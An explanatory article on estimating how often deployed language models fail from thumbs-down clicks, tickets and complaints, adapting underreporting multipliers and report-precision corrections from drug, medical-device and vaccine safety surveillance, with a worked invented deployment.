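# Estimating how often language models fail from user reports and complaints

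## How a failure becomes a report

Estimating failure rates from user reports means using complaints about a deployed language model to infer how many bad answers it gave. Companies that run chatbots collect large numbers of thumbs-down clicks, support tickets and similar signals. These counts don't directly measure the failure rate, because some users never notice that an answer was wrong, some notice but don't report it, and some complain about answers that had nothing wrong with them. Drug and medical-device regulators have long faced the same problem, and much of the method comes from public health.

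Here, a *failure* is an answer that meets a written definition of error or harm, whether or not anyone noticed it. The *failure rate* is the share of answers in a given period that are failures. A *report* is any signal a user sends that an answer was bad.

To analyze risk, an operator needs to know how often failures happen as well as which ones can happen. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. An operator can often judge severity from a single case, but estimating probability requires counting both failures and answers. Counting failures takes a lot of work because somebody has to read the answers and check them.

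*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a government system for collecting reports of AI incidents may cost agencies less than other kinds of oversight, because other people send in the evidence and nobody has to monitor continuously. Relying on other people also means that some incidents go unreported, and the California report lists underreporting among the main challenges for such a system.

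Reports reach an operator, or the public, through several channels:

- Many chat interfaces put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, so that a click attaches to one particular answer.
- Users also complain in the chat itself ("that's not what the document says"), and the operator has to find those messages in the logs.
- A support ticket takes more effort than a click and usually comes with more detail.
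- App reviews are public, but they tend to describe the product as a whole and rarely identify the answer that went wrong.
- Public incident reports cover cases that somebody thought worth publishing; the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses a machine learning model to gather them from the news.

Public channels in particular lack a count of how many answers the chatbots gave. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) classified 58.39% of the risks that chatbot users described "in the wild" under validity and reliability, a category that includes invented facts and misunderstood requests. This figure is a share of complaints, so it would be the same whether the chatbots were wrong once in ten answers or once in ten thousand.

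### The chain

For a failure to show up in the operator's count, five things have to happen in order:

1. The model fails.
2. The user notices.
3. The user blames the model.
4. The user decides to report it.
5. The operator's system records the report.

Reporting in medicine involves nearly the same steps. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found that voluntary reporting depends on people identifying a problem, associating it with a device and then submitting a report. FoodNet, the US surveillance network for foodborne disease, shows the steps as a pyramid, with each layer smaller than the one beneath it. Some people exposed to a germ fall ill, some of those see a doctor, some of those give a specimen, and so on through the laboratory to the health department.

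Fluent writing makes failures harder for users to notice. One complaint in *Towards Trustworthy AI* concerned a legal brief containing sources that ChatGPT had made up. An invented source looks much like a real one, so a user who never looks it up won't know there is a failure to report.

People can blame the wrong cause even when the damage is obvious. The Institute of Medicine describes a patient who has a procedure in hospital, goes home, and later takes a new complaint to a doctor who does not connect it with the procedure. Such events rarely reach the reporting system. Similarly, a programmer might paste in code from a chatbot, see the program break a week later and suspect something else. Users can also blame themselves for asking badly.

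Whether users report a failure depends on how much effort it takes. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Safe Medical Devices for Children* (2006), the voluntary reporting form of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and devices, used phrases that were too difficult for many consumers, such as "concomitant products" and "event abated". Clicking a thumbs-down button is far easier, but users still have to think it is worth doing.

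Reports can be lost at the recording stage. The same 2006 study describes how Endovascular Technologies, a device maker, admitted withholding 2,600 incidents from the FDA between 1999 and 2001, while reporting 172 malfunctions. Chatbot operators can lose reports unintentionally, for instance when a support agent files a complaint about a false answer under "billing".

### The formula

Each link after the first has a pass rate, the share of failures reaching that link that get through it. Multiplying the four pass rates gives the *reported share*, the fraction of all failures that lead to at least one report. If half of the remaining failures get through at each link, only one in sixteen leads to a report. One minus the reported share is the *underreporting rate*, and one divided by the reported share is the *multiplier*, the number of failures for each one reported.

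The other quantity is *report precision*, the fraction of reports that describe a real failure under the written definition. Together they give the basic formula:

true failures = reports × report precision ÷ reported share

Multiplying the number of reports by precision, the share of reports that describe real failures, gives the number of valid reports. This equals the number of reported failures only if each one has exactly one report, so the analyst has to merge duplicates first. Dividing the result by the share of failures that get reported gives the total number of failures.

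Public health agencies routinely use this kind of calculation. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, started from 72,218 laboratory-confirmed infections a year with the bacterium *Campylobacter*. They multiplied by 52.8 to allow for people who never saw a doctor, never gave a specimen or had a test that missed the infection, which gave about 3.8 million infections. After excluding infections caught abroad or from something other than food, they estimated 1.87 million illnesses, with a 90% credible interval from 696,000 to 3.76 million. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, and much of the width must come from the adjustments, since the laboratory count is fairly reliable.

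Their multipliers also vary widely between diseases. The multiplier was 1.7 for invasive *Listeria*, a dangerous infection for which they assumed that 90% of patients seek care. A multiplier therefore applies to a particular kind of failure, and an overall multiplier holds only for the mix of failures it was estimated from.

The food calculation has no term for report precision because Scallan Walter and colleagues chose not to correct for false positives. They reasoned that when a sick person sought care and the laboratory found a germ, the germ was the most likely cause. A thumbs-down comes with no comparable evidence, since the user may have disliked a correct answer or hit the wrong button. For language models, the formula therefore needs to correct for false reports as well as unreported failures.

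### An invented deployment

In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers in a month, and 42,800 of them are failures. Users notice 35% of the failures (14,980) and report 20% of those they notice (2,996, or about 3,000). The 20% combines the steps of blaming, deciding and recording. Users also give a thumbs-down to 2,000 answers that are not failures.

| Quantity | Number | Can the analyst see it? |
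|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Failures | 42,800 | No |
| Failures that users notice | 14,980 | No |
| Failures that users report | about 3,000 | No |
| Thumbs-down on answers that were not failures | 2,000 | No |
| All thumbs-down | 5,000 | Yes |

The dashboard shows 5,000 thumbs-down, or 0.5% of answers. The true failure rate is 4.28%, more than eight times as high. The reported share is 35% × 20% = 7%, so the multiplier is about 14. Report precision is 3,000 ÷ 5,000 = 60%. The formula then gives 5,000 × 0.60 ÷ 0.07, or about 42,860 failures. This is slightly more than 42,800 because the calculation rounds 2,996 up to 3,000.

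The estimate is too high without the correction for mistaken reports and too low without the correction for underreporting. An analyst who allows for underreporting but counts every thumbs-down as a real failure gets 5,000 ÷ 0.07, or about 71,400 failures. One who removes the mistaken reports but doesn't allow for underreporting gets 3,000, a rate of 0.3%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected rate on the dashboard. The raw count is right only if precision happens to equal the share of failures that users report, and there is no reason to expect that.

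The calculation above started from true values that an analyst would not have. The analyst sees only the 1,000,000 and the 5,000 in the table, and those two numbers are consistent with many different failure rates. If the precision were 90% and the reported share 30%, there would have been 15,000 failures, a rate of 1.5%. If the precision were 40% and the reported share 2%, there would have been 100,000 failures, a rate of 10%. More months of the same data would not show which is right, so the analyst has to get the precision and the reported share from another source, such as an audit.

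An error in the reported share changes the estimate more than an error of the same size in precision, because the share is small and sits in the denominator. Putting the share at 5% instead of 7% raises the estimate to 60,000 failures, while putting precision at 62% instead of 60% raises it only to about 44,300.

Similarly, the FDA says in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that its database of device reports can't be used alone to determine how often an event occurs. Its reasons include underreporting, inaccurate reports and a lack of information about how often people use the devices. The first two correspond to the reported share and report precision. A chatbot operator mostly avoids the third problem because its servers log every answer, but an outsider working from app reviews or news stories faces all three.

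Operators sometimes divide by the number of ratings instead of the number of answers, which produces a different error. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that feedback rates in production deployments range from 0.5% to 5%, and that dissatisfied users are overrepresented among those who respond. In one deployment it cites, raw feedback put quality at 34%, against a corrected estimate of 83%. The corrected estimate comes from a statistical adjustment rather than a check of the answers, so it deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, the ratings made bad answers look about four times as common as they were (66% against 17%). In the invented deployment, dividing thumbs-down by all answers made failures look one-eighth as common as they were. A "negative feedback rate" shown on a dashboard without its denominator could contain either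 error.

### Waiting for reports and looking for failures

Collecting thumbs-down ratings is *passive surveillance*, which means waiting for people to report problems. *Active surveillance* means searching for problems in a defined set of cases, whether or not anyone reported them. The FDA's *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005), a guidance document on monitoring drugs after approval, describes active surveillance as an organised, continuous process that "seeks to ascertain completely the number of adverse events". One of its examples is a survey of patients who fill a prescription for a particular drug. The natural equivalent for a chatbot is an *audit*, in which reviewers draw a random sample of all answers, reported and unreported, and check each one against the written definition. Because the analyst knows how many answers were sampled, they can calculate the failure rate directly.

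Actively asking for reports can make facilities much more likely to send them. In 2002 the FDA began a pilot programme called MedSun, which trained risk managers to recognise and report device problems and which has some elements of active surveillance. The Institute of Medicine reports that 252 of the programme's 350 facilities sent in at least one report in 2007, compared with only 267 of the thousands of facilities outside it. Some of that gap may reflect which hospitals joined, but it is too wide to be explained by differences in how often devices fail.

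Active surveillance finds missed cases only at the steps of reporting that it searches. FoodNet is an active system, so Scallan Walter and colleagues assumed that it captured every laboratory-confirmed infection at its sites. They still needed the multiplier of 52.8 for *Campylobacter*, because the search begins at the laboratory and most infections are never confirmed by one. Similarly, an operator who follows up every support ticket can learn which tickets describe real failures, and so improve the figure for precision, but cannot find failures that no user noticed. Finding those requires a search that starts with the model's answers.

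Passive reports keep one advantage over an audit, which is coverage. A reporting system can reveal harms that nobody thought to list in advance, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, and it draws on every answer instead of a sample. In the invented deployment, an audit of 1,000 random answers would find about 43 failures, enough to estimate a rough overall rate. But if ten of the million answers contain some rare and serious error, the audit has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. If users report these errors independently at the ordinary 7% rate, the chance that at least one appears among the 5,000 thumbs-down is slightly above 50%.

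## What drug and device safety found about underreporting

The operator of the invented chatbot could not see that users reported only 7% of its failures. Drug regulators can't see what share of harm is reported to them either, but researchers have often measured it by searching thoroughly for harm in a group of patients and checking how much had been reported to the authorities. Most of it had not been, and the reported share varied so much between studies that it is risky to apply a figure from one setting to another.

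### Drug reactions

An adverse drug reaction is a harmful effect of a medicine. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, took 43 estimates of underreporting from 37 studies in 12 countries. Each estimate was the percentage of reactions found by intensive data collection that had never reached the local, regional or national reporting system. The median was 94%, and the interquartile range (the middle half of the estimates) was 82% to 98%.

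The table converts these rates into multipliers and applies them to the 3,000 valid reports in the invented deployment, where the true number of failures is 42,800.

| | Underreporting rate | Reported share | Multiplier | Estimated failures | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 82% | 18% | 5.6 | about 16,700 | 1.7% |
| Median | 94% | 6% | 16.7 | 50,000 | 5% |
| Upper quartile | 98% | 2% | 50 | 150,000 | 15% |

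The median gives a fairly good answer here only because the example's reported share, 7%, is close to the median for drugs. An operator who knew only the drug literature would have to allow for the whole range, in which the highest estimate is nine times the lowest. Even that range is too narrow, since about half of the results lie outside it.

The spread looks much smaller in percentages than in multipliers. A rise in underreporting from 94% to 98% is only four points, but it cuts the reported share from 6% to 2% and so triples the estimate. For the same reason, averaging multipliers gives the wrong estimate. Suppose users report 18% of one group of failures and 2% of another group of the same size. The overall reported share is 10%, so the correct multiplier is 10, but averaging the two groups' multipliers, 5.6 and 50, gives about 28.

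Hazell and Shakir found that doctors reported serious reactions more reliably in some groups of studies than in others. In five of the ten general practice studies, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five of the eight hospital studies, the median for more serious reactions was still 95%. Another 19 studies looked at particular pairs of a drug and a serious reaction, and their median was 85%. An analyst could therefore multiply reports of serious reactions by 5, 7 or 20, depending on which group of studies they used.

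### Medical devices

A survey by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed reports of device problems from one organisation to the next. For GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986), investigators asked a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about ten kinds of device, including heart valves, infusion pumps and anaesthesia machines. Each hospital described one significant problem from 1984. The investigators then contacted every organisation that the hospital had told, and repeated this until they either found the report at the FDA or reached an organisation that had not received it or passed it on. Chelimsky (1987), in *Medical Devices*, presented the results to Congress:

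| Stage | Share of problems | Multiplier at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff identified the problem | 100% (1,175 problems, scaled up from the sample) | 1 |
| The hospital told an outside organisation | 51% (593 problems) | 2 |
| The manufacturer's central files had a record | 12% | about 8 |
| The FDA's files had a record | under 1% | over 100 |

For the same set of problems, an analyst has to multiply the reported count by 2 or by more than 100 to estimate the true total, depending on where the reports are counted. Likewise, a chatbot operator counting clicks and an outsider counting published incidents would need very different multipliers for the same failures.

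Much of the loss after the first stage came from ordinary office habits. Hospitals made 83% of their outside reports by word of mouth. More than half of the reports to manufacturers went only to a regional office, which might not forward them. Independent monitoring organisations received about 8% of the hospitals' reports and passed none of them to the FDA. More than half of the hospital staff did not know they could report to the FDA.

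Hospitals were less likely to report a problem outside the hospital if it had injured a patient, and one of the unreported problems involved a death. Chelimsky also found that hospitals reported problems almost twice as often when a warranty, service contract or exchange agreement covered the device, presumably because they wanted it repaired. Chatbot users who hope for a refund have a similar reason to write in, so paying customers may report more often than free users even if both get equally bad answers.

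These figures probably understate the losses, because the survey included only problems that staff had noticed and remembered. It also can't show how often devices fail, since GAO chose devices that experts considered troublesome and asked for only one problem per hospital.

The survey covered a period before December 1984, when a rule began requiring device manufacturers to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), only about 25% of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. A 1990 law extended the duty to hospitals and other facilities, but GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that these facilities had failed to report roughly 5,000 device-related deaths between 1992 and 1995 that the FDA learned of only from manufacturers. Meanwhile, reports from manufacturers almost quadrupled.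 The FDA dealt with deaths and serious injuries first and left nearly 50,000 malfunction reports waiting for almost two years.

MedSun, the FDA's training network, had a much larger effect on the number of reports per hospital. GAO later noted that the FDA had received 0.045 reports per hospital before the network existed, and that hospitals in the network sent an average of about 7.5 a year. If the earlier figure is also annual, this is about a 167-fold increase.

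The two figures also allow a rough check on the 1986 survey. If MedSun hospitals report every problem, and other hospitals have just as many, then the old system received reports of 0.6% of problems (0.045 ÷ 7.5). MedSun hospitals probably miss some, which would make the old share lower. This agrees with GAO's finding of under 1%, although the check assumes that the two groups of hospitals are similar and their reports equally accurate.

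### Harm in hospitals

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General, is the medical study that most resembles an audit of a chatbot. Investigators took a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of harm. Physicians then reviewed the 420 suspicious cases and identified 302 harmful events. After that, the investigators asked the hospitals whether their internal incident systems had a report of each event.

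The hospitals responded about 293 events and said they had reports of 40, or 14% (95% confidence interval 10% to 18%). Estimating the true number of events would therefore mean multiplying the number of reports by about 7, or plausibly by anything from 5 to 10. The true share reported may be somewhat higher, because the hospitals were searching for two-year-old reports and may have lost or withheld some. All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, so a lack of reporting systems doesn't explain the missing reports.

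Seriousness again made little difference. Staff had reported 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. The type of event mattered far more:

- Staff reported all five falls that caused an injury.
- They reported 7 of 29 cases of delirium or another change in mental state.
- They reported 2 of 17 cases of low blood sugar.
- They reported none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much fluid through a drip.

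These numbers are small, and the inspector general's table has 48 categories, so some extreme results would turn up by chance. If staff reported every type of event at the same 14% rate, 24 cases would all go unreported about 3% of the time, which isn't remarkable among 48 categories. But staff would report five out of five falls only about once in 20,000 times. Falls do seem more likely to be reported than other events. The obvious reason is that a fall happens at one moment, in plain view, and hospitals train their staff to report it.

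The investigators also asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported the other events. For 62% of all events, the administrators thought that staff had not considered the event reportable, often because there was no visible mistake or the harm was an expected side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not this time. If staff had reported all of those, the reported share would have risen only to 38%. Reminding staff to be diligent can't recover cases that they don't recognise as reportable, and none of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews had a list of events that staff must report. Chatbot users, similarly, have rarely seen the operator's written definition of a failure.

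### Reasons for not reporting

García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies from 36 countries that asked professionals what kept them from reporting. They sorted the answers using an extended version of a list that the British physician Inman proposed in 1976. The two most common reasons were "ignorance" (86.2% of studies), which includes not knowing how to report or believing that only serious reactions count, and "lethargy" (84.6%), which covers lack of time, lack of interest and putting things off.

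Those percentages are shares of studies, so they don't mean that 86.2% of professionals are ignorant of the system. Within the studies that mentioned each reason, an average of 37.8% of respondents cited ignorance and 33.3% cited lethargy. Some less famous reasons were about as common by that measure. An average of 37.4% said they couldn't get hold of the form, and 34.4% said it was nearly impossible to be sure the drug had caused the reaction. Age, sex and profession had little influence on underreporting.

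The surveys have the same weakness as the reporting systems, because they depend on people choosing to respond. Response rates were as low as 16.4%, and none of the 65 studies described the people who didn't answer. Professionals who ignore questionnaires may well be the ones who ignore reporting forms, and their reasons for not reporting could differ from those the respondents gave.

Patients are a closer match for chatbot users. *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues, 2017) covers 15 studies of what stops patients from reporting. In 14 of them, people didn't know enough about the reporting system, and in the seven that measured awareness, about 75% of participants had not heard of it. Patients were also unsure whether reporting was their job or the doctor's, and some struggled with the forms. Others saw no benefit in reporting a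 reaction that would go away once they stopped the medicine. In two British surveys, 62% and 86% of respondents said that only serious reactions were worth reporting.

A thumbs-down button under each answer solves some of these problems, but it doesn't help when users aren't sure the answer was wrong or expect nobody to read their feedback. It may also miss failures that users can easily fix themselves. A user who gets a good answer after rephrasing the question may not report the bad one, much as a patient may not report a rash that has cleared up.

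### What remedies achieved

The best evidence on increasing reports comes from a Cochrane review, a systematic review that follows a strict published method. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) covers 15 studies, eight of them randomised trials. The most successful method combined a teaching session with a reminder card and a report form. Across five studies with 21,655 participants, it tripled the number of reports (ratio 3.00, 95% confidence interval 1.53 to 5.90). In one study, adding questions about drug reactions to the hospital's discharge form doubled reports.

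Shalviri and colleagues rated this evidence low-certainty. For most other remedies, including letters, financial incentives and a link to the form in patients' electronic records, the evidence was too weak to tell whether they worked.

Tripling the reports would still leave most reactions unreported. Starting from the median in Hazell and Shakir's review, the reported share would rise from 6% to 18%, and the multiplier for estimating total reactions from reports would fall from about 17 to 5.6. An analyst who kept using the old multiplier would wrongly conclude that harm had tripled. Such a rise in reports without a rise in failures is called *stimulated reporting*. The error may also change over time, since García-Abeijon and colleagues cite several studies in which the effect of training wore off.

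None of the 15 studies counted false reports, so nobody knows how these remedies affected report precision. In the trials of the teaching session, reports in which the drug was very likely to blame rose by a factor of 2.48, compared with 3.00 for all reports. This weakly suggests that some of the extra reports were poorer, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. A chatbot operator who makes the feedback button more prominent faces the same uncertainty and would need to measure both precision and the reported share again.

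### Vaccine reports by type of event

The United States has unusually detailed figures on how the reported share differs between kinds of harm. They concern the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from health workers, manufacturers and the public about anything harmful that happens after a vaccination. Rosenthal and Chen (1995), in *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events*, estimated its completeness by dividing one rate by another:

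reported share = reports per million doses ÷ true cases per million doses

Earlier work took the true rate from controlled studies. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) used the same method with newer data. Its true rates came from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which connects vaccination records to the medical records of about nine million people. The Datalink recorded 5.14 cases of anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, per million doses of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. VAERS received 1.31 reports per million doses, which implies that about 25% of cases were reported.

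VAERS had reports of 13% to 76% of anaphylaxis cases and 12% to 64% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, depending on the vaccine. Miller and colleagues also cite earlier estimates of 68% for polio caused by the oral polio vaccine, 47% for a bowel obstruction after the rotavirus vaccine, and under 1% for rash after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The 47% estimate came from capture-recapture, a way of comparing two lists of cases.

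Mild harms can be almost absent from passive reports. *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States*, a published comment on headaches after vaccination, compares two counts. One study found 95 headaches among 665,000 vaccinated people (0.014%) in VAERS, a passive reporting system. A project that actively questioned 526 people also found 95 (18%), a rate more than 1,200 times as high. Many of the 95 people in the active project might have had a headache that week anyway, so the 18% rate is a poor measure of vaccine harm. The gap between the rates still shows how few people report a headache when nobody asks them.

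Some of the variation in the VAERS figures comes from the method rather than from people's behaviour. The 64% for Guillain-Barré syndrome after a human papillomavirus vaccine depends on a true rate calculated from a single case among 2.8 million doses. A second case in the Datalink would have halved the 64%. The figures also depend on whether researchers checked the reports. For anaphylaxis after one pneumonia vaccine, Miller and colleagues give a share of 13% when only confirmed cases were counted, and 27%, over slightly different years, when every report with the right diagnostic code was counted. Unchecked reports include false ones, which inflate the share.

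Other differences probably do reflect how people report. After the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine, VAERS received reports of 55% of expected Guillain-Barré cases among men in the US military and 15% among civilian men of the same ages. Miller and colleagues suggest that military reporting policy explains the higher figure, which comes from only five reports. The highest share for anaphylaxis, 76%, followed the same vaccine, when health agencies were urging doctors to report. A study described in the National Academies' *Vaccine Safety Forum* (1997) also found that reporting rates differed substantially between US states.

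### Why one multiplier fails

In May 2026 the US senator Ron Johnson suggested that covid vaccines could have killed 3.9 million people. According to IBTimes UK's *Fact Check*, he multiplied 39,000 deaths reported to VAERS by 100, on the grounds that people report fewer than 1% of adverse events. Science Feedback examined a similar claim from 2022, in which Steve Kirsch multiplied 10,000 deaths by 41 to get 410,000.

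The first problem is that a multiplier for all events combined doesn't apply to each kind of event. The table shows the results if an analyst has 100 valid reports of each of five events and multiplies each count by 100.

| Event | Reported share | Cases behind 100 reports | Estimate using 100 as the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio after the oral vaccine | 68% | about 150 | 68 times too high |
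| Bowel obstruction after the rotavirus vaccine | 47% | about 210 | 47 times too high |
| Anaphylaxis after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | 25% | 400 | 25 times too high |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2012–13 flu vaccine | 12% | about 830 | 12 times too high |
| Rash after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | under 1% | over 10,000 | too low |

None of these shares is for deaths, so the table can't give the right multiplier for Johnson's claim, but it makes 100 look implausible for something as serious as a death. The source of the number is also doubtful. When PolitiFact checked an earlier version of the claim, it could not find a Harvard study showing that people report only 1% of deaths. A study cited for a similar claim tested a different, automated system and did not explain how it arrived at 1%.

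The second problem is report precision. As Wisconsin Watch (2026) points out, a VAERS report doesn't mean that the vaccine caused the event. Some people die soon after a vaccination for unrelated reasons, and their deaths can enter the database. Multiplying the raw count by 100 counts each of these deaths as 100 vaccine deaths.

A single multiplier can mislead a chatbot operator even when it is exactly right on average. Suppose a quarter of the failures in the invented deployment are obvious, such as an answer in the wrong language, and the rest are hidden, such as a made-up fact. Users report 22% of the obvious failures and 2% of the hidden ones, so they still report 7% overall. The operator knows this overall share from earlier work and has already removed the false reports.

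| Kind of failure | True number | Valid reports | Estimate using the overall multiplier (14.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10,700 | 2,354 | about 33,600 |
| Hidden | 32,100 | 642 | about 9,200 |
| All | 42,800 | 2,996 | 42,800 |

The estimated total is correct, but hidden failures appear less than a third as common as obvious ones when they are actually three times as common. An operator who used this breakdown to set priorities would work on the wrong problem. Hospital administrators raised a similar concern with the inspector general's investigators, saying that underreporting could draw resources towards events that are easy to identify, such as falls, and away from ones that develop slowly, such as blood clots.

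The estimated total also becomes wrong as soon as the mix of obvious and hidden failures changes. If the operator fixes half of the obvious failures, the true number of failures falls by 12.5% to 37,450. Valid reports fall from 2,996 to 1,819, so the estimate drops by 39%. If the hidden failures double instead, the true number rises by 75%, but the estimate rises by only 21%. In both cases, the estimate makes the change look better than it is.

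It is better to use a separate multiplier for each kind of failure, as the food-poisoning estimates do for each germ. But the military and civilian figures for Guillain-Barré syndrome suggest that the share of cases reported can differ between groups of people even for the same harm and the same vaccine. Using more categories also leaves fewer cases for measuring each share. And no multiplier works for a kind of failure that nobody reports, because multiplying zero reports still gives zero. The hospitals, for example, had no reports of fluid overload among the sampled patients.

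Partly for these reasons, drug regulators mainly use reports to notice new kinds of harm. They often use disproportionality statistics to check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large part of the reports about one drug. They can do this without knowing what share of reactions get reported, but the result doesn't tell them how often the reaction occurs.

### What carries over to language models

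Chatbot operators have a clear advantage over drug regulators because their logs are complete. VAERS researchers often have to ask manufacturers how many doses they distributed, and some of those doses never reach a patient. Miller and colleagues think that counting unused doses made their estimate too low when they found that 12% of Guillain-Barré cases after the 2012–13 flu vaccine were reported. An operator can avoid that error and audit the chatbot's answers, much as the inspector general's investigators reviewed patients' records.

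The log is in some ways a better record than a hospital chart, because it has the full text of the answer that the reviewer needs to judge. A chart contains only what doctors and nurses thought to write down, so the physicians who reviewed it could miss unrecorded harm.

The main difference is that a false answer often has no symptoms. Someone with anaphylaxis is likely to end up in an emergency room whether or not anyone reports it to VAERS, which is why the Vaccine Safety Datalink can provide a true rate. When a user believes an invented quotation, usually no separate record of the error exists.

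The lack of symptoms also limits what an operator can learn by surveying users, the way GAO surveyed hospitals. In the invented deployment, users notice 14,980 failures and report 20% of them. From a perfect survey of what users had noticed, the operator would learn that 20% share, multiply the reports by 5, and estimate about 15,000 failures. The estimate would miss the other 27,820 because users didn't notice them.

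The median of 94% for drugs is therefore not a sensible default for chatbots. The ease of clicking should raise the share of failures that users report, while unnoticed errors should lower it, and the drug studies don't show which effect is larger. Al Dweik and colleagues noted that there was no estimate even of how many drug reactions patients report. The closest parallel is probably with failures that cause harm outside the conversation, such as when somebody follows wrong advice about a dose and falls ill. The operator's log contains the advice but not the illness, so the operator learns of the illness only if the user or a doctor connects the two and reports it.

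## Collecting and counting the reports

A chatbot operator can usually trace a complaint to the answer that caused it. It still takes some work to turn clicks, tickets and angry messages into a count that fits the formula (reports × report precision ÷ reported share). The operator has to:

1. Write down what counts as a failure.
2. Choose whether to count answers, conversations or users.
3. Match each report to an answer, and count the answers that users saw in the same period.
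4. Merge reports about the same answer.
5. Sort the reports by type of failure.
6. Check a random sample of reports to estimate their precision.

Reviewers need a definition of failure before they read the complaints. Without one, they will tend to define a failure as whatever users complain about, which makes report precision look better than it is.

### What to count

The label "a bad answer" is too vague for two reviewers to apply in the same way. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues' *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) used language models to label messages by topic, apparent user satisfaction and several other features. To check the method, people labelled 149 conversations. A commentary by Thoughtful Technologist, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, discusses how well those people agreed, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they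 always agree. Kappa was 0.46 for the topic and only 0.13 for the quality of the interaction.

The satisfaction labels had some use. In a passage that National Review quotes, the paper reports that messages asking for information or advice scored higher both with the satisfaction classifier and in users' own feedback. So the two measures can give the same ranking of broad kinds of request. But when people agree this little, any figure for the share of bad conversations depends heavily on who labels them.

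A more usable definition of failure might cover answers that misstate a checkable fact, cite a source that doesn't exist or are in the wrong language. It should also specify whether common borderline cases, such as outdated facts and refusals, count as failures.

The next choice is the unit. Suppose the million answers in the invented deployment came from 200,000 conversations with 50,000 users.

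| Unit | Total | With a thumbs-down | Thumbs-down rate | With a failure | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 42,800 | 4.28% |
| Conversations | 200,000 | 4,000 | 2% | 30,000 | 15% |
| Users | 50,000 | 2,500 | 5% | 20,000 | 40% |

All of these rates for the month are correct. Mistakes happen when someone mixes the units, such as by dividing 5,000 thumbs-down by 200,000 conversations. The result, 2.5%, is neither the share of answers nor the share of conversations that received a thumbs-down.

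The multiplier also depends on whether the operator is counting answers or conversations. If users reported a real failure in 2,500 of the 30,000 conversations that had one, the reported share for conversations is 8.3% and the multiplier is 12. An operator who used the multiplier for answers (14.3) would estimate about 35,700 such conversations, which is 19% too many.

In Google's logs, the feedback rate also depends on the unit counted. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), but those ratings fell in about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%). Anyone comparing two companies' feedback rates would need to know which unit each company used.

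Failure rates are usually best measured per answer. Longer conversations have more chances to go wrong, so the rate per conversation can rise just because people chat for longer. Counting users is better for finding out how many people a problem affected.

### Matching, merging and sorting

A user may open a ticket in June about an answer from May. That report belongs in May's count, because the operator will divide that count by the number of answers given in May. Late reports also make the newest month look too good. If a tenth of the reports about May's answers arrive in June, a count on 31 May will be 10% too low, and the chatbot will seem to have improved since April. Waiting the same time after each month ends, say 30 days, before counting its reports avoids this.

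The denominator should include only answers that users saw and could have reported through the channel in question. If a quarter of the million answers had gone through a voice interface with no buttons, the thumbs-down rate would be 5,000 out of 750,000, or 0.67%. An agent may produce dozens of intermediate outputs before it replies, and including those would make the rate look much lower.

The next step is to merge duplicate reports, because one user can click thumbs-down, complain in the chat and open a ticket about a single answer. Those three reports count as one failure, whereas the same false answer given to two users counts as two. The operator should therefore merge reports by the answer's ID, not by the text of the complaint. It also helps to record which channels each failure was reported through, since the overlap between two channels helps estimate how many failures both missed.

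Combining reports from different channels is hard when each channel has its own database. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, OpenAI needed substantial engineering work to combine its feedback channels.

Sorting reports by type lets the operator apply a separate multiplier to each kind of failure. Reviewers should use the types in the written definition, which may differ from the options on the feedback form.

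### Ratings and feedback forms

Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in only a very small share of interactions. The 0.6% at Google includes both, and Morandi and Viswanathan write that users often give explicit feedback on less than a few percent of interactions.

People give much more feedback when asked. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of an AI agent for genetic analysis in which 11 participants agreed to send feedback after each completed analysis. They sent 96 responses over 111 conversations, a rate of 86%, and individual rates ranged from 67% to 100%. The 86% probably underestimates how often they gave feedback after an analysis, because one analysis could take several conversations. The general public would no doubt respond less often than these participants, but the gap between 0.6% and 86% is so wide that asking must make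 a large difference.

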